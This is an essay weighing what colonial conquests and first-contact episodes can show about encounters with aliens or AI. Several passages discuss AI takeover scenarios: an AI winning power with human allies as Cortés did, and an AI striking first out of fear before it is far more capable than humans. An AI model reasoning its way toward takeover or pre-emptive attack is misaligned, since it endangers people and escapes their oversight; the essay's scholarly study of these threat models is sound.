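Our treatment of animals could still affect what happens to us, but only if something causally connects the two. An AI trained on what people write and do might learn that the strong are allowed to use the weak. A god or an alien civilisation might punish cruelty, but we would need evidence that they cared about it before expecting punishment, and our guilt is not evidence of that.

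## What conquest and first contact between societies can and cannot show

In *The War of the Worlds* (1898), H. G. Wells wrote that readers should remember what humans had done to animals such as the bison and the dodo, and what European settlers had done to the Tasmanians, before judging his invading Martians too harshly. He asked whether we are "such apostles of mercy as to complain" if Martians made war in the same spirit.

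Dick (2018), in *History*, traces these Martians to the astronomer Percival Lowell, who thought he could see canals on Mars, built by a dying civilisation to manage its water. Wells still found Lowell's case very convincing in 1908. He was also wrong to write that settlers had wiped out the Tasmanians entirely. Settlers killed hundreds of them, and in the 1830s the colonial government moved most of the survivors to Flinders Island, where many died of disease. But descendants of others still live in Tasmania, where about 30,000 people identified as Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander in the 2021 census.

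### Columbus as a warning and a celebration

The best-known modern version of the comparison comes from the physicist Stephen Hawking. In a 2010 television series, quoted by Heussner (2010) in *Stephen Hawking*, he said that a visit from aliens would turn out for humans much as Columbus's landing in America had for the Native Americans. Khan (2010), in *Scientists weigh in on Stephen Hawking's alien warning*, notes that he had been making such statements since at least 1996. He imagined the aliens as nomads who had used up their own planet and travelled between sources of supplies. He repeated the comparison in 2016 (National Geographic, 2018).

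Others had used Columbus to express hope. NASA began its first search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) on 12 October 1992, exactly 500 years after he landed. Charbonneau, in *Imaginative Cosmos*, quotes a scientist who compared listening for alien signals to sailing the high seas without knowing what peoples lay ahead. This comparison casts humans as the explorers rather than, as Hawking did, the people the explorers reached.

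People who study aliens have long worried about AI too. *SETI, artificial intelligence, and existential projection* (Charbonneau, 2024) describes a 1971 conference in the Soviet Union where American and Soviet scientists discussed whether AI might destroy our world. In a 2014 newspaper article, Hawking and three other scientists wrote that we were preparing for AI about as badly as if a superior alien civilisation had announced that it would arrive in a few decades and we had replied that we would leave the lights on.

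In 2020 the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo used the conquests of Mexico and Peru to argue that an AI might take over the world without being vastly more capable than everyone else. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers. Two years later he had conquered the Mexica, often called the Aztecs, with the help of tens of thousands of local allies who had their own quarrels with the Mexica. An AI might also find human allies. But the conquests are much weaker evidence about what an AI would want than about what it could do.

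### Deaths from disease and deaths by intent

Hickman and Boatright write in *Stranger danger* (2017) that contact with Europeans reduced native populations in the Americas by up to 90 per cent. Most historians think disease caused a large share of those deaths. Smallpox reached the Mexica capital in 1520 and killed its new ruler, Cuitláhuac, about 80 days into his rule. The Spaniards did not know how smallpox spread, and they had reason to want the people alive, since they hoped to tax them, convert them and make them work.

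Deaths from disease and deaths from mistreatment are hard to separate, however. Suppose an epidemic would kill 30 per cent of a well-fed population but kills 60 per cent because an army has taken the harvest. Every victim dies of the disease, but half would have lived if the army had left the food alone. On the Caribbean island of Hispaniola, Spanish officials counted about 60,000 native people in 1508 and about 26,000 in 1514. The island's first recorded smallpox epidemic began in 1518. Earlier epidemics may have gone unrecorded, but hunger and forced labour in the gold mines certainly killed many people.

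We can't assume that a different kind of newcomer would cause a similar death toll. Baum and colleagues point out that an alien disease might be devastating because we would have no immunity to it, or harmless because it had evolved in creatures too unlike us. It might also spare us but kill our crops. An AI wouldn't carry diseases, although it could design them. The 90 per cent figure that makes the comparison with Columbus so frightening therefore depends partly on a biological accident, and we can infer little from it about what the newcomers wanted.

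### Conquerors who disagreed

Different groups of Spaniards had different purposes. The crown wanted revenue and Christian subjects, settlers wanted gold, land and workers, and friars wanted converts. Some of the friars also wanted to stop the settlers. In 1542 King Charles issued laws that banned the enslavement of native people and limited settlers' rights to their labour. Settlers in Peru rebelled and killed the viceroy who tried to enforce them, and Charles withdrew one of the most important laws.

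In 1550 he suspended new conquests and summoned a panel of theologians and lawyers to Valladolid. They had to decide whether Spain could justly make war on native peoples before preaching to them. The scholar Juan Ginés de Sepúlveda argued that it could, for four reasons:

- The native peoples were barbarians whom wiser people should govern.
- They had committed crimes against nature, such as idolatry and human sacrifice.
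- War would save the people they would otherwise sacrifice.
- Conquest would make it easier to spread Christianity.

The friar Bartolomé de las Casas read out his reply over several days. He argued that the native peoples were fully rational and governed themselves well, that war would teach them to hate Christianity, and that a war to prevent sacrifices would kill more innocent people than it saved. The panel met again in 1551, but no collective verdict survives. Both men claimed to have won, and the conquests eventually resumed.

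A native observer would have expected protection after hearing only Las Casas, or war after hearing only Sepúlveda, but neither speech was a good guide to what settlers thousands of kilometres away would do. Sepúlveda's argument also shows that concern for others can be a reason for conquest, since two of his four reasons were supposed benefits to the conquered. An AI or an alien civilisation might be less divided than Spain was, which would make it more predictable to anyone who knew its goal. But if that goal was bad for us, nobody on its side would argue for us.

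### Weaker societies that fared better

Contact has not always led to conquest. Ethiopia defeated an invading Italian army at Adwa in 1896, using modern rifles bought from Europeans. Siam, now Thailand, gave up territory to Britain and France but kept its independence, partly because it was a useful buffer between their colonies. Japan signed humiliating treaties in the 1850s under threat from American warships, then built its own industry and navy, and by 1899 had ended foreigners' exemption from its laws.

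These countries could impose losses on an attacker, play rivals off against each other or catch up. Humans could do none of this against a single agent that reliably got its way, although rivalry between several such agents might help us. Japan took about forty years to catch up, while its rivals' technology improved at a human pace. We might never get that close to an AI that was improving itself.

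New Zealand shows what can happen to an agreement when the balance of power changes. In 1840 about 80,000 Māori and 2,000 Europeans lived there. That year more than 500 chiefs signed the Treaty of Waitangi with the British Crown, nearly all of them in its Māori version. In the English version the chiefs gave up sovereignty, but in the Māori version they gave the Crown *kāwanatanga*, or governorship, and the Crown promised them *tino rangatiratanga*, full authority over their lands and treasures. By the early 1860s settlers outnumbered Māori, and the colonial government went to war and confiscated more than a million hectares of Māori land.

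In 1975 New Zealand set up a tribunal to investigate breaches of the 1840 Treaty of Waitangi, and since the 1990s governments have apologised, returned some land and paid compensation, though only for a small part of what Māori lost. Māori could use the treaty because they had survived, could vote and could persuade other New Zealanders that its promises still mattered. A more capable agent might also keep an old promise, but only if it cared about keeping its word or had to answer to someone who did.

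India's treatment of North Sentinel Island is the optimists' best example. Perhaps a hundred people live on this small island in the Bay of Bengal, and they fire arrows at most visitors. In 1880 a British officer abducted six of them. The two adults soon died, and he sent the four children back with presents. Indian anthropologists later brought coconuts, and in 1991 some islanders peacefully took them from the visitors' hands. India ended these visits in the 1990s and bans outsiders from approaching, largely because they could bring diseases to which the islanders have no immunity. When the islanders killed two fishermen in 2006 and an American missionary in 2018, India didn't punish them.

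This disproves the claim that the strong always destroy or exploit the weak. But India gives up very little by leaving the island alone, and it has been less careful where more was at stake. On Great Nicobar, further south, the government has approved a huge port, an airport and a new town, despite warnings that the project could destroy the Shompen, a people of a few hundred who mostly avoid outsiders. India's restraint also depends on its laws and on public sympathy, which the islanders probably know nothing about. From what they can see, it would be hard for them to tell whether the government is protecting them or has forgotten them. Humans would have the same difficulty if aliens were keeping Earth as a nature reserve.

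### How the weaker side read the newcomers

According to a famous story, the Mexica ruler Moctezuma let Cortés into his capital because he took him for the returning god Quetzalcoatl. The historians Camilla Townsend and Matthew Restall reject it. Cortés never said in his letters that anyone had taken him for a god, and the story appears only in accounts from decades later. By then it flattered Spaniards and let some native writers blame the defeat on Moctezuma's superstition. The Mexica did call the Spaniards *teteo*, usually translated as "gods", but Townsend points out that the word had wider uses. She emphasises that Moctezuma gathered intelligence and held councils, as a ruler facing a dangerous army would.

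Other scholars, including H. B. Nicholson and Davíd Carrasco, think that the Mexica had an older belief in Quetzalcoatl's return and that it may have influenced Moctezuma. Because the surviving accounts were written late, we can't use the story as a plain example of how people respond to a superior power, though the late date doesn't prove that Spaniards invented the belief.

A similar dispute concerns Captain James Cook, who anchored at Kealakekua Bay in Hawaii in January 1779, during a festival for the god Lono. Priests led him through ceremonies at a temple. He left in early February, but a broken mast forced him back a week later. After Hawaiians took one of his boats, he tried to take their king hostage, and they killed him on the shore.

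The anthropologist Marshall Sahlins argued that Hawaiians had received Cook as a form of Lono. On his account, Cook's departure fitted the ritual calendar but his return didn't, which made him a threat to the king. Gananath Obeyesekere replied in 1992 that Cook's deification was a European myth. In his view, Hawaiians treated Cook as a chief, and the king wanted his help in a war against Maui. Sahlins answered that Obeyesekere had credited Hawaiians with the practical reasoning of modern Europeans, and so had not taken their own way of thinking seriously. The anthropologist Clifford Geertz, who reviewed both books, found Sahlins more persuasive.

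Both men could be partly right, since people can honour a visitor as sacred and still hope to use his guns. Yet even a perfect understanding of Cook's rituals or his character would not have told Hawaiians what was coming. Cook did not plan the epidemics that followed. American businessmen overthrew the Hawaiian monarchy more than a century later, so the first agent to arrive may not be the one whose purposes matter most.

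### What would have revealed their aims

The Mexica had some evidence about the Spaniards before Cortés landed. An expedition under Juan de Grijalva had visited the coast in 1518, exchanged beads for gold and left, which suggested that the Spaniards were traders. The best evidence was on the Caribbean islands, where Spaniards had been ruling native people for a quarter of a century. Someone who knew what had happened on Hispaniola could have made a good guess about what would happen in Mexico, because the Spaniards on the islands were the same sort of people with the same ambitions, and they no longer needed the islanders' goodwill.

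The newcomers' private writings would also have helped. Two days after landing in 1492, Columbus wrote in his journal that fifty men could subdue all the islanders and make them do whatever he wanted. Official documents could be misleading, though. The governor of Cuba sent Cortés to explore and trade but gave him no authority to found a colony. A Mexica spy who read those orders would have learned what the governor wanted but been wrong about Cortés. Similarly, an AI's instructions show what its developers wanted, which may differ from what the AI wants.

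The Spaniards' violence was also informative, but it came late. In October 1519 they massacred thousands of people in Cholula, and Moctezuma received them in his capital a few weeks later. He may have understood the danger and thought that fighting them openly would be worse. A weaker party's welcome is therefore poor evidence of what it believes.

The Spaniards' conduct on Hispaniola is evidence of how they treated people they had power over. We would have no comparable evidence about aliens unless we could find another species they had met. We can study earlier and weaker AI systems, but they have not had the kind of power that the Spaniards had on Hispaniola.

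### Denning's critique

The anthropologist Kathryn Denning has questioned what such cases can contribute to SETI. In *Ten Thousand Revolutions* (Denning, 2006), she observes that SETI scientists tend to rely on single cultural analogies, whereas scholars of human societies are more likely to compare many cultures. She says anthropologists rarely use one situation to predict another. They might say that one event could lead to a second under a long list of conditions, and the second to a third under another long list.

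She illustrates the danger with the astronomer Christiaan Huygens. In 1698 he took dark spots on Jupiter for clouds, and from them inferred rain, then plants, animals, reasoning creatures, houses, farming and eventually astronomers. Even if each of ten such steps had an 80 per cent chance of being right given the ones before it, the whole chain would have only an 11 per cent chance.

In *The History of Contact on Earth*, Denning (2010) asks whether the familiar cases of contact are useful data about behaviour or only rhetorical illustrations, and examines common myths about the meeting of the Mexica and the Spanish. She later suggested that these analogies may now be worse than useless. Nobody can check a comparison with aliens who may not exist, whereas a scientist who uses a desert as a stand-in for Mars can eventually send a spacecraft there. Each retelling can also reinforce a false picture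 of the source case, as Wells's did for the Tasmanians.

The writer Michael Michaud, whom Dick quotes, takes the opposing view that until we have confirmed information about aliens, our only two methods are analogy with ourselves and probability based on human history. NASA's *Archaeology, Anthropology, and Interstellar Communication* reports that historians who advised the agency took a middle position. They recommended that it study analogies as rough guides and prefer cases in which ideas passed between cultures to cases of physical encounter. That preference makes sense for SETI, which expects a radio signal, but it is less help with an AI that already runs on our computers.

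Hickman and Boatright defend the gloomier cases against Denning. They list encounters between Europeans and Native Americans, modern humans and Neanderthals, humans and mastodons, and rats and rarer animals, all of which ended badly for one side. But their table is titled "Tragic Encounters", so it would hardly have included encounters that ended well. They also repeat Wells's mistake by saying that no Tasmanians are left to dispute Denning's more hopeful remarks about the long-term results of contact. They do acknowledge that they have no data on encounters between unrelated species that both have human-level intelligence.

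Some uses of history remain valid despite Denning's critique. A single case can refute a claim about what always happens, as North Sentinel does, or draw attention to an overlooked possibility, such as a treaty with two meanings. Neither use requires aliens to resemble Spaniards. That resemblance is needed to estimate how likely aliens are to conquer us, which is how Hawking used the Spanish case.

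### Beneficial, neutral and harmful contact

Baum and colleagues sort many possible contacts with aliens into beneficial, neutral and harmful ones, to avoid relying on one story. The beneficial group includes merely discovering that aliens exist, and even an attack that fails and leaves us with their technology. Contact could be neutral if we never noticed the aliens, or if the excitement of finding them were offset by the trouble of looking after stranded alien refugees. The harmful group is the largest, but Baum and colleagues give no probabilities and warn that the group's size doesn't make harm the most likely result.

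The aliens would probably get their way, so the outcome would depend mainly on whether they valued only their own civilisation or the same things everywhere, and on how fast they expanded. Baum and colleagues argue that a civilisation growing exponentially would probably have either filled the galaxy, in which case we would have seen it, or exhausted its resources and collapsed. Most surviving civilisations would then be ones that use resources sustainably and have little need of ours. An important exception is a civilisation that expands as fast as it sustainably can, which would probably consume the Earth's resources and destroy us if we got in its way.

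This argument is more careful than the comparison with Columbus, but it also rests on an analogy. Baum and colleagues cite Easter Island as an example of growth followed by ecological collapse. Many archaeologists now doubt that this collapse happened, and in 2024 a team led by the geneticist Víctor Moreno-Mayar found no sign of it in ancient DNA. The island's best-documented disaster began when slave raiders from Peru took about 1,500 people in 1862 and 1863. The few who returned brought smallpox, and after further deaths and emigration, only about 110 islanders remained in 1877.

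The argument is also weak evidence about AI. We haven't seen an AI expanding through space, but that doesn't show that one built on Earth would expand slowly. Even if rapid growth always ended in collapse, that might happen long after the AI had used up everything we need.

### Striking first out of fear

Two sides that mean each other no harm may still fight because neither can be sure of the other's intentions. The economist Thomas Schelling gave the example of a householder who goes downstairs with a gun and finds a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But each may shoot because he fears the other is about to, and knows the other has the same fear.

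Suppose two civilisations of similar strength each value peace at 100, being attacked without warning at 0, and striking first at 80, whatever the other side does. Each should strike if it thinks the chance of being attacked is more than 20 per cent. If each sees a 10 per cent chance that the other is hostile and certain to attack, that alone does not justify striking. But if each also thinks a peaceful neighbour has a 15 per cent chance of attacking out of fear, the total risk is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.15, or 23.5 per cent, and both strike even though both wanted peace. By contrast, in the conflict between humans and AIs that Salib and Goldstein described, each side gained by attacking even if it knew that the other would not.

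Something like this may have happened in the Mexica capital in May 1520. While Cortés was away, his deputy, Pedro de Alvarado, attacked unarmed people at a religious festival. He said afterwards that they had been planning an uprising. Historians doubt that there was a plot. The massacre itself caused an uprising, which killed hundreds of Spaniards and drove the rest out of the city.

Distance makes intentions harder to check. Aliens 50 light years away see us as we were 50 years ago. If they sent a weapon at half the speed of light, it would take 100 years to arrive, so we would have had 150 years to change since the moment they saw. They might hold back because we could have become peaceful, or attack at once because we could have become dangerous. Baum and colleagues consider aliens who value all civilisations and might destroy ours early to protect the rest, since a civilisation becomes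 harder to destroy as it spreads. They advise us not to look like a rapidly expanding species, and suggest limiting greenhouse gas emissions partly because observers on other planets could detect them.

Hickman and Boatright think uncertainty could instead lead cautious species to keep silent. Each would hear nothing, wonder whether the others had a good reason to hide, and stay quiet, even if all of them were friendly. Silence is much safer than war, but the species would learn nothing about each other.

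The more powerful an agent already is, the less reason it has to attack out of fear that others will attack it or, in an AI's case, that people will build a rival. An AI might therefore be most likely to attack for these reasons before it is far more capable than us. Humans who are unsure of an AI's intentions might also attack it then, while they still have a chance of winning.

### Both sides were human

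In every conquest or contact between societies, both sides were human. Within weeks of landing, Cortés could talk to the Mexica through two interpreters. One was a Spaniard who had lived among the Maya, and the other was Malintzin, an enslaved woman who spoke Mayan and the Mexica's language, Nahuatl. Each side recognised the other's gifts, threats, insults and grief. Spaniards and native people had children together. The people of Tlaxcala, who fought Cortés before joining him, could see that he would welcome help against a common enemy.

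Hickman and Boatright doubt that we could communicate so well with aliens. They think we might share little besides mathematics, because words get much of their meaning from a way of life. Vakoch (2014), who edited the NASA volume, expects a species that evolved independently of us to be "radically Other". An AI trained on human writing would understand our words far better than Cortés's interpreters understood each side's words, but it would have no human body or childhood, and no need to eat.

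Shared needs also caused much of the harm. Settlers took farmland because they ate the same kinds of food as the people living there, and they enslaved people whose bodies could do the work they wanted done. An alien might have no use for our fields or labour. But the similarity between conquerors and conquered also supported the strongest argument for mercy. Las Casas insisted that all the peoples of the world are human, and his opponents could not easily deny it because they wanted to baptise the people they were conquering. An AI or an alien could agree that we are all human without seeing that as a reason to treat us better.
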